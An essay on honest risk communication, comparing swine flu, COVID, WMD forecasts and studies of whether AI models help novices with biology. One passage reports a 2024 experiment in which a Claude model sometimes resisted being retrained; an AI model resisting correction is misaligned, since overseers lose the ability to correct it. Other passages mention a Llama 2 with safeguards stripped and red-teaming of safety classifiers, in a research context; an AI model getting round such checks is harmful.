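If a researcher correctly warns of a 5% risk, there is a 95% chance that the disaster won't happen. If it doesn't, listeners who remember the warning but not the probability may take her less seriously next time.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found signs of this in the records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. In their 2009 study, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. They controlled for other differences between tornadoes and places, but the comparison can't fully rule out other causes, and it doesn't directly show that people ignored the warnings.

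In a 2015 experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, volunteers repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night, with advice from a computer. Different groups received different proportions of false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly improve people's decisions or make them follow the advice more often, but telling them the probability of freezing did both. A volunteer who is told there is a 30% chance of freezing has less reason to feel deceived when the roads don't freeze.

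These results may not carry over well to AI, because warnings about AI often have no date. People in tornado country receive many warnings with a place and an expiry time, and can check each one the same day.

Many people think AI safety advocates have already cried wolf. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described people discounting the advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". In early 2025, one AI safety advocate looked for predictions that had failed. None of the accusations she had collected cited one, so she asked for examples on Twitter. Nobody sent her a specific prediction of catastrophe that had proved false, but she could easily have missed some, because fewer than 10,000 people saw her request and many of her followers agreed with her about AI.

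She mostly found proposals for regulation. In 2023 the nonprofit Future Society recommended strict rules for a class of models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The class began at 10²³ training operations, and Meta had already released a model above that limit. She thought the limit was a mistake but not a false prediction. A regulator who inspects every model because one in a thousand might be dangerous expects to find nothing wrong with nearly all of them. Another example was closer to a false alarm. The protest group StopAI had reportedly claimed that any model above the same limit risked causing extinction, though she could not confirm the report.

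People also accuse OpenAI of raising a false alarm when it delayed releasing its GPT-2 model in 2019. The company was worried about misuse such as misinformation, and had not predicted a catastrophe.

Clearer cases of misleading emphasis appear on social media. In late 2024, researchers published an experiment in which a Claude model sometimes resisted being retrained to behave worse. An anonymous account popular with worried readers presented this as a sign that "you and everyone you love might be dead soon", without explaining that the researchers had set up the situation. One person who had worked on the paper complained that the account often came close to crying wolf. A reader defended the post as a fair summary because it quoted the original.

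The advocate also thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most. That would be a fair test of people who were nearly certain it would appear by then, but not of someone who gave it a 60% chance, or who expected it to arrive and probably be safe. A reader who put the chance of doom at about 90% expected people to accuse him of crying wolf if humanity survived. He wrote that he was willing to accept that, since outcomes with a one-in-ten chance are not that uncommon.

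### The case for telling the truth

Leahy and Gabe think that people should be honest about grave matters even when they believe that honesty makes disaster more likely. One reason for this strict rule is that a lie takes a decision away from the person who hears it. *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world* gives the example of someone who robs a bank and hands the money to a friend, claiming to have won it at poker. The friend may be better off, but if he would have refused stolen money, he has lost the chance to do so. The minister who hears "50%" from a researcher who believes it's 5% is in the same position. He may care more than she does about the downsides of a precaution, and her lie keeps him from acting on that concern.

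The principle is less helpful for deciding how much to volunteer. Nobody can mention every belief in every conversation, and a researcher who talks about hacking at a hacking conference isn't deceiving anyone.

Someone who cares only about consequences has to weigh the benefit of the lie against the damage if people discover it. In the earlier example with three precautions, lying about a 5% risk left the public 4 units better off if only the cheapest precaution was available. Suppose people who discover the lie will ignore the next warning, which is about a real 50% risk with all three precautions available. Those precautions would have been worth 49 + 40 + 10 = 99 units. The lie is then worth telling only if the chance of discovery is below 4/99, or about 4%.

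Lies also damage research, because people in AI safety use one another's estimates as evidence. In the discussion of *A Dissent on Honesty*, one participant suggested weighing the harms and benefits of lying to find the best amount, which might be more or less than people lie now. Another replied that a community trying to understand the world accurately together has a particular reason to tell the truth. If some researchers inflate their p(doom) for the public's benefit, their colleagues can't tell which published estimates to rely on.

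Honesty has drawbacks as well. One reader in the crying-wolf debate argued that politicians won't act urgently on a message full of caveats. Leahy and Gabe accept that someone who speaks frankly will lose influence at first, but they expect everyone to gain if enough people do it together. The road-salt experiment suggests that giving people a plain probability can make them more willing to act, though salting a road is much cheaper than halting an industry.

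The argument from consequences is weakest for people who are sure that disaster is close. A speaker who thinks this is the last warning that will matter has little reason to protect her credibility for the next one. But she may be wrong, and the public may then remember what she told them when she warns them again.

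## What happened when precaution and prediction were mixed in public health and biodefence?

Health officials often have to act on a danger before anyone knows whether it is real. The records of several American decisions are good enough to compare what officials believed with what they did and what they told the public.

### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, refused to go to hospital with a respiratory illness, went on an overnight hike and died. Government scientists found he had swine flu. They believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), commissioned by a later health secretary, reconstructed what happened next from files and interviews. By March, investigators had found 13 sick men at Fort Dix and signs that up to 500 recruits there had caught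 the virus. They knew of no human outbreak elsewhere.

On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't compare numbers at the meeting. They gave Neustadt and Fineberg these figures afterwards, when hindsight could have lowered them, though some had also given probabilities anonymously to other researchers within weeks. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. A month earlier he had written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968.

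The claim grew as officials passed it on.

| Date | Who | The risk as they put it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most of the advisers, privately | 2% to 20% |
| 13 March | David Sencer, head of the CDC, in a memo | A "strong possibility" |
| 15 March | A senior health official, to the health secretary, David Mathews | "Unknown" |
| 15 March | Mathews, to the White House budget director | Evidence that there "will be a major flu epidemic", with a million American deaths projected |
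| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, to the public | "A very real possibility" |
| Soon after | Theodore Cooper, Mathews's assistant secretary for health, to Congress | "A good likelihood" |

Mathews's note also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each outcome had a 10% chance, the chance of another 1918 was 1%. Even Kilbourne, who expected the virus to spread, thought the illness would be fairly mild.

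Neustadt and Fineberg could not tell whether Mathews believed his own note. Sencer may have convinced him, he may not have thought it through, or he may have wanted to impress the official who controlled the money. Mathews later told them that any probability above zero was enough for action, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the chance had been only "two or five percent". Ford was more careful than Mathews. He told the public that nobody knew how serious the threat was, and then asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

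Reuel Stallones, a dean of public health who sat on the advisory committee, explained the reasoning with a table of four cases. Public health was safe in every case except the one where a pandemic came and there was no vaccination programme. By this reasoning, the programme is the right choice at any probability of a pandemic above zero, but only because the table leaves out the programme's cost, its side effects and the other diseases that health workers would have to neglect.

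Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) counted some of those costs, estimating that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion and assuming that buying and giving the vaccine would cost about $1 per person. For 215 million people, this makes the action threshold about 3.6%, if the vaccine prevented the entire loss. If the government paid for everyone but only half the population was vaccinated, the threshold would be about 7%, and if only a quarter was, it would be about 14%. The advisers' private estimates ranged from below 3.6% to above 14%, so the decision depended on estimates they hadn't discussed.

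Schoenbaum and colleagues found that, with a 10% chance of an epidemic, offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best option, but a programme for people aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted. Their paper came out on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began. Little more than a quarter of adults took part.

One of the advisers, Russell Alexander, wanted to make the vaccine but keep it in storage until swine flu reappeared. He asked what evidence would make the government stop short of vaccinating everyone, and nobody answered. CDC staff objected to waiting because the vaccine took two weeks to work, while an infected person fell ill within days and air travel could carry the virus across the country before the shots took effect. Alexander expected more warning than that. Even if he and the staff had agreed about the probability of a pandemic, they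 could still have disagreed about what to do.

Sencer's memo tied manufacture and vaccination to a single "go or no go" decision, and Cooper continued to describe the probability of a pandemic as unknown, which left no estimate to lower as months passed without an outbreak. An adviser who said 10% in March might have thought that, if a pandemic was coming, there was a 70% chance of an outbreak somewhere by October. When October came without one, that adviser should have lowered the estimate to about 3%.

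Between 1 October and 16 December the programme vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as any earlier flu campaign. Health workers found only one case of swine flu without a direct link to pigs. Doctors also reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people. The government stopped the programme because, without an epidemic, the benefits of vaccination did not justify even a rare side effect.

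Sencer lost his job a few weeks later. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than underreact. That is a fair point about unequal losses, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Alexander, because making and storing a vaccine is also a strong reaction to 13 sick men. They also write that the CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918 and that someone on Mathews's staff raised it. That account is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which gave the 1918 death toll in the second item on its list of facts.

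Even at a 20% chance of a pandemic, the most likely outcome was that none would come, so its absence doesn't show that the advisers were wrong. Kilbourne's own estimate does look too high, because three dates are very little evidence for an 11-year cycle. Neustadt and Fineberg list overconfidence in such theories first among the programme's faults. But the probability was inflated mostly in memos and testimony, after the experts had formed their beliefs. The plan's worst defect was that it never required anyone to reconsider, which would have been a defect at any probability.

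### Early 2020

Officials in 1976 treated a modest probability as nearly certain, while many people in the first weeks of COVID-19 treated one as nearly zero. Scott Alexander criticized journalists for the second mistake. His essay puts more of the blame on how people used forecasts than on the forecasts themselves.

Years earlier, the epidemiologists Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) had pointed out in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* that officials have to decide on early action while the threat is still modest. Closing schools or vaccinating millions will almost certainly do some harm, though comparatively little, while the disease may do far more.

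Waiting for certainty is dangerous because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an official who waits two weeks will face about 25 times as many. Early preparation may also be cheap enough to pass the cost-loss test even when an epidemic is unlikely, so a government can order masks and tests in January while expecting not to need them.

Officials also had reason to keep quiet. Claremont Review of Books' *Covid Catastrophes* recounts that in late February a career health department official contradicted the White House by publicly predicting that the virus would affect large parts of the population. President Trump then replaced the health secretary as head of the coronavirus task force. Anyone watching could conclude that even an accurate warning was risky.

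Inaction alone doesn't show what the officials believed. An official who gave a pandemic a 10% chance and did nothing made a reasonable estimate but chose a bad threshold for acting, while one who gave it a 1% chance may have underestimated the risk. To tell these mistakes apart, a historian would need officials' private estimates from those weeks, like the ones Neustadt and Fineberg collected.

### Masks and herd immunity

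In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who directed the US government's infectious disease institute, said on *60 Minutes* that the general public didn't need masks. A few months later he gave a different reason for this advice, saying that if he had endorsed masks, people would have panicked and bought up the supply that health workers needed. Kerrington Powell and Vinay Prasad called this a noble lie in a Slate essay, which The Trumpet also carried as *The noble lies of COVID-19*.

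The essay itself contains the best evidence for the defence. Emails released under the Freedom of Information Act show that Fauci gave the same advice in private. If he had believed that masks worked and had only feared a shortage, he would have had little reason to discourage a single correspondent from wearing one. The Surgeon General and the World Health Organization also gave the public this advice, as the Claremont Review of Books notes, and it was the conventional view before the pandemic.

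So he probably meant what he said in March. If so, his later statement was the misleading one, because it presented an honest mistake as a strategy. He may also have had both reasons, and the worry about supplies may have made him less inclined to question his doubts about masks. Precaution would then have distorted his belief, but by making a protective measure seem less useful rather than by making the danger seem greater. The emails can't rule this out, because a person who has persuaded himself says the same thing in private as in public.

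*Reflections and Revisionism*, a law review essay by a public health scholar, counts the early statements against masks among the "clear errors" of the pandemic response. Officials could have saved masks for hospitals without those statements, by saying that masks might help but nurses needed them first. Fauci feared that this would start a run on masks. Capitalism Magazine's *Lying to the Public for Their Own Good* (2021) quotes Powell and Prasad's reply that experts on infectious disease are not necessarily experts on how people behave.

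The other charge concerns herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an outbreak dies down. Early in the pandemic, Fauci cited the usual estimate of 60% to 70%. Late in 2020 he began to say 70% or 75%, and then "75, 80, 85 percent". According to the *New York Times* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dr. Fauci, Straussian* (2020), he acknowledged raising the figure deliberately, partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear it. In Deccan Herald's *How much herd immunity is enough*, he explains that he gave the lower figures when polls found that only half of Americans would take a vaccine. When the share rose to 60%, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit".

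In the simplest model of an epidemic, the herd immunity threshold is

1 − 1/R,

where R is the number of people an infected person would infect if nobody were immune. A threshold of 70% corresponds to an R of 3.3, and 85% corresponds to 6.7. Moving from one to the other therefore implies that the virus is twice as contagious, and a poll about vaccines is no evidence of that. In December 2020 Fauci told an online audience, as Harvard Gazette's *Anthony Fauci* (2020) reports, that vaccinating "75 percent, 80 percent" of the population might bring life close to normal by the end of 2021. His listeners couldn't know how much of that number came from virology and how much from opinion polls.

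Other experts told the *Times* that the early range was almost certainly too low, so Fauci's later figures were probably closer to the truth. He was wrong to hold back a higher estimate until he thought people would accept it. Whether that was a lie or selective emphasis depends on how sure he was of the higher figure. There is no sign that it affected his own belief, but the figures he gave the public combined his estimate with his judgement of what people would accept.

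### Forecasts of biological attack

Congress set up a commission on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction after the attacks of September 2001. The WMD Commission's *World at risk* (2008) forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

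By the deadline, terrorists had not killed large numbers of people with either. In April and May 2013, two Americans posted letters containing ricin, a plant poison, to President Obama and other officials, but nobody died. These letters may still be enough to make the forecast true. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, is quoted in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* as saying that the forecast depended on a government estimate in which an "attack" could be a single letter bomb that killed one person or a few.

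Few readers of the forecast would have pictured an attack as small as a letter. In the WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), a report card on the government's progress, the chairmen warned of a probable attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". They applied a probability that covered small attacks to an enormous one, much as Mathews had combined the likelihood of a flu outbreak with the death toll of 1918. They also wrote that plans must assume that what is likely "WILL occur". That assumption can be sensible for designing hospitals or stockpiles, but as a description of the risk it turns a probability of a little over 50% into 100%.

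The commission could not easily claim that its warning had prevented the attack. In its report card, it gave the government an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack and concluded that the danger was growing faster than the defences.

The chairmen listed four grounds for their forecast: terrorists were trying to get these weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, their networks had global reach, and the materials were becoming easier to obtain. These are reasons to think an attack was possible and perhaps becoming more likely, but they don't show why the probability over five years should be above 50% rather than, say, 5%. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complains that the original report never explained the figure, beyond saying that the commission had talked to many experts.

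A 50% chance over five years amounts to about 13% a year if the danger is constant. After 14 months without an attack, the chance of one in the time remaining should have fallen to about 42%. The chairmen reported that a quarter of the time had gone and that the risk had continued to grow. They could have been right, but they needed evidence of growth strong enough to outweigh the months without an attack. Cato makes a similar complaint about another commissioner, Graham Allison. In 1995 he expected nuclear terrorism against American targets by the end of the decade. In 2004 he judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade more likely than not, and two years later he repeated this without shortening the period.

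One failed forecast at slightly over 50% is almost no evidence that the forecaster was overconfident, and two such forecasts would both fail about a quarter of the time. The lack of a derivation for the commission's forecast is better evidence that its credence was inflated. But Sokolski, at least, understood the forecast in a much milder sense than the public did, so the wording caused some of the trouble.

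The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* suggests why such estimates might be too high. American assessments of biological threats give too much weight to narrow technical details and too little to the social and scientific conditions that affect what terrorists can do. An analyst who knows that a germ can be grown in a laboratory may overlook how many people have tried and failed to make a weapon.

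Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, surveyed a wider group of experts because judging whether research is too risky requires some idea of how likely anyone is to use bioweapons. They called this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty". No large biological attack became public in the ten years after their survey appeared in *Science*. An expert who had given such an attack a 90% chance would have seen a one-in-ten outcome, while a forecast of 20% would fit easily with what happened. The lack of a known attack is therefore a test of the experts who confidently expected one, but it provides little evidence about whether the others were calibrated.

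### Could a pandemic end humanity?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. By existential catastrophe he means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that Ord doesn't justify either number.

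Ord and Thorstad agree about most of the facts on natural pandemics. Plagues that killed a quarter to a half of a region's people did not end civilisation there. Ord infers from the fossil record that the natural risk of extinction has been below 1 in 2,000 per century, and Thorstad adds that the record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. Crowding and travel have since made people more vulnerable, and medicine has made them less so. Thorstad objects that none of this supports Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000. He doubts that even one of 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would end civilisation. A reader replied that this was the wrong test, because the worry is about natural pandemics far deadlier than COVID-19.

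Ord supports his 1 in 30 estimate of existential risk from engineered pandemics by describing laboratory accidents, the Soviet weapons programme and growing access to biotechnology. Thorstad accepts much of this but thinks it falls far short of justifying the estimate. A thousand-page report for the US government on research that makes viruses more dangerous included no scenario worse than 80 million deaths. Ord mentions that the Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists and stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox, but leaves out an expert's judgment that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A few groups might want to kill everyone, but that doesn't show they will be able to.

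Thorstad also claims that most experts reject high estimates like Ord's, but this is the weaker part of his case. In the post he supports it with two papers and that one expert on the Soviet programme, and refers readers to earlier posts for more. The papers criticise alarm about amateur biologists and mass-casualty terrorism, and one concludes that a terrorist attack would most likely use an imperfect germ and crude equipment. Ord could agree, since his estimate concerns the worst case over most of a century, not the most likely attack. Another reader made the related point that amateur biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and nobody can have data on it yet, which means Ord has no data for his 1 in 30 either.

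*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Most forecasters also put the risk of natural pandemics below the historical rate, usually because of modern medicine. These results give Thorstad some support, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart the risks are, and the forecasters, like Ord, had no past human extinctions on which to base their estimates.

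If Thorstad is right, Ord's figure is an inflated credence, but Thorstad has shown only that the published argument is thin. Ord might have better reasons that he would rather not publish, since a convincing account of how to kill everyone with a virus would be dangerous. The tournament's organisers left one question on biological risk out of the main event because of this kind of concern. But Thorstad says he has struggled to get people to tell him what the threat is supposed to be, and outsiders can't give much weight to reasons that nobody will show them.

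Ord and Thorstad disagree much less about what to do. Ord reports that companies that make DNA to order check only about 80% of orders for dangerous sequences, and that the treaty banning biological weapons has a tiny staff and no effective way to enforce it. Thorstad agrees with most of this. If the risk were 1 in 3,000, a hundred times smaller than Ord thinks, it would still amount to about 2.7 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. That could justify checking the remaining 20% of orders, but not everything that might be worth doing at 1 in 30. A donor choosing between this and other causes would still need to know which number was closer to the truth.

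## What do the warnings about AI and biological weapons show?

Nobody can run an experiment on whether a pandemic could end humanity, which is partly why Ord and Thorstad disagree so much. Some warnings about AI are easier to test. Since 2023, researchers have warned that a language model could help people with little training make a known virus. An experiment can test this by giving one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then comparing their progress. The largest laboratory trial of this kind took place in the summer of 2025, after AI companies had begun to act on the warning.

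### The papers of 2023

In June 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and four colleagues described an exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and explained in general terms how people obtain them. Later that year SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave people with some biology training a version of Meta's Llama 2 model with its safeguards removed. The participants found several, but not all, of the steps for obtaining the 1918 flu virus.

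Neither experiment had a control group. The researchers measured what people can learn from a chatbot, but they didn't ask anyone to look for the same information with a search engine, so they couldn't measure uplift, which is how much the chatbots added.

A critic on LessWrong checked every citation about biological weapons in a policy paper on whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models. The critic counted a model as adding to the danger only if people couldn't easily get the same information elsewhere and a lack of information was what stopped them from making a weapon. If nearly all the difficulty lies in the laboratory work, a model that supplies facts removes very little of it.

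Hardly any of the citations passed. One led to an essay that called the risks largely speculative. Another led to Anthropic's summary of more than 150 hours of expert testing, published without the data. The student experiment was the only one on whether chatbots help novices, and several other policy documents also relied on it. A reader who saw all these citations could easily think many people had tested the claim. The doubts disappeared as the claim moved from one document to the next, as they had in the swine flu memos of 1976.

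The critic had shown that the public evidence was much weaker than it looked, but some of the criticism went too far. The policy paper did not claim that existing models were already too risky, as a footnote made explicit. The critic also suspected that Open Philanthropy, which had funded many of the groups involved, was paying for alarming results. But a researcher at another organisation it funded said that, as far as they knew, Open Philanthropy had asked for specific work only once, a project of case studies on standards. Another reader pointed out that it had also funded a paper arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. Nobody produced evidence that the authors disbelieved their own warnings, so the charge of a noble lie is unsupported.

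One of the SecureBio authors conceded most of this. The team had discussed a search-engine control and decided against it, and the author agreed that their study didn't show that current models significantly increased the risk. The author still expected future models to increase it, because a model can be a cheap tutor as well as a source of facts. A beginner could ask it the questions that students normally take to a senior colleague. The author wondered whether the sceptics would also bet that AI would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years.

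Few people would take that bet, and it is a good argument for expecting some uplift eventually. But it doesn't indicate how much uplift to expect, and the experiments are hardly relevant to it because they tested models from 2023. Another reader remarked that electric lighting also helps people who make weapons.

Some biosecurity researchers said they had stronger evidence that was too dangerous to publish. One of them admitted that this secrecy makes the field hard to judge, because a researcher could misread a secret example and others would be unable to check it.

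### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires them once a model reaches a certain ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction, or when the company can't yet establish that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, though it had ruled out the need for them in its previous model. The company wanted to develop and refine the safeguards before they became necessary, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

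Programs called classifiers now monitored conversations with the model and blocked a narrow class of harmful answers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It used more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the model. It warned that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions.

OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a web browser and carry out tasks. It treated the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, that it did not have "definitive evidence" of this capability and had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

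Both companies therefore said in writing that their precaution was not a finding. Neither gave a probability, though, and a company without definitive evidence could have a credence of 5% or 80%. The safeguards are also weak evidence of how likely the companies thought the danger was. They use some computing power and wrongly block some questions, but the harm they guard against is enormous, so a company could reasonably adopt them at a low credence.

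Statements from OpenAI's staff were more alarming than its system card. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that "the risk is very real", nearly the phrase President Ford had used about swine flu. He added that the company couldn't "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. These statements are consistent, since a risk can be real without being likely. But someone who read only the first would get a different idea of what OpenAI had found.

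The press went further. In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, a Fortune article whose full headline refers to bioweapons, Nolan (2025) wrote that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, and several paragraphs later reported that the company lacked definitive evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted OpenAI's definition of "High" and mentioned that the company was taking precautions, but did not mention that it lacked definitive evidence.

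OpenAI's wording made this mistake easy. To switch on its safeguards, it gave a model that might be dangerous the same "High capability" label it would give a model that had proved dangerous. Readers can take any precaution as a sign of danger, as happened in some of the mobile phone experiments, and this label gives them more reason to do so.

AI companies have a practical reason to act before the evidence is in. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the 2025 laboratory trial, argues in an article for METR that classifiers take months to build and that they improve with use. A company that starts only when a trial finds danger will be late. The trial began a month after Opus 4 came out, and the results appeared the following February. If Anthropic had waited for them, it would have run Opus 4 for about nine months without the safeguards. It had already released Opus 4.6 by the time the results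 appeared.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices tried to do the laboratory work themselves. Most were undergraduates from around Boston, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

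For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the share of each group that completed each task. The final row uses the more exact figures from the full paper.

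| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance. Four people succeeded with AI and five without, a difference that is not statistically significant. But with so few successes, the true effect could range from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only 36% of the time.

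The researchers had expected far more people to finish than did. They chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. An effect that large is easy to detect, so about 150 people seemed enough. Because the researchers overestimated how much AI would help, their study was a weaker test of whether it helped at all.

Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had finished, so this estimate deserves less weight than the main result.

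Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

In some ways the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, and Active Site considers the harmless virus simpler to make than influenza. But the trial may also have understated how useful AI can be. The participants had little practice with the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. A determined person could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

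The trial does answer one complaint from 2023. The critic had found no research behind the policy paper that could have produced a reassuring result. This trial could have produced one, and to some extent it did, even though one of its funders, Sentinel Bio, supports work on preventing pandemics. Another funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members would presumably welcome a reassuring result. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board.

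### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The table gives their median forecasts for the share of people who would complete all three core tasks, as reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column divides the figure with AI by the figure without it.

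| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

The superforecasters came closest to the actual figures. They were nearly right about people without AI, so almost all of their error came from expecting AI to double the success rate. The virologists thought that 30% of novices would succeed with only the internet, more than four times the true figure, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was when they were beginners. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, which is close to the estimate from the pooled tasks and a smaller proportional increase than the superforecasters expected.

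The ranking also deserves little weight. Parry and colleagues tested differences between groups and found none that were statistically significant, and a different set of 17 virologists might have given quite different answers. The survey did not sort people by how worried they were about AI, either.

The respondents clearly overestimated how many people would succeed. A 27% success rate in the AI group would have meant about 21 people finishing, and even the superforecasters' 16% would have meant 12, but only four finished. The evidence against their view of how much AI helps is weaker. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

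In the 2022 tournament, forecasters had underestimated AI's progress on exam questions and mathematics, but here they overestimated what novices would achieve with AI's help. Someone who had learned from the tournament to raise every forecast about AI would have done worse here.

### A small change in the risk

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

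Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

There are reasons why the good news led to such a small change. The question includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. It is also about 2028, when people will have better models than those of 2025. Respondents expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

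They would have reacted more strongly to bad news. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median risk of 0.7%. This asymmetry isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a forecaster would lower her estimate to 0.2% if AI proved useless and raise it to 0.7% if AI helped as much as in the imagined trial. If she gives the bad news a one-in-five chance, her starting estimate should be 0.3% by Carlsmith's rule, because 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 0.7% = 0.3%.

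A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% would change few decisions about safeguards. Suppose the outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would prevent a tenth of the risk. The safeguard would be worth up to $300 million for that year at the higher estimate and $200 million at the lower one, so the trial matters only if the safeguard costs between those amounts. The bigger uncertainty is whether safeguards on AI models prevent a tenth of the risk or a thousandth of it, and the survey didn't cover that.

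### Why the novices failed

People drew opposite lessons from the trial. Some thought the novices failed because laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people gain only through experience. If so, better models might not help much. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough, in which case the result would soon stop being reassuring.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for an answer in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA-joining task they studied, participants first had to work out which pieces to use. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces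 and another four the wrong method.

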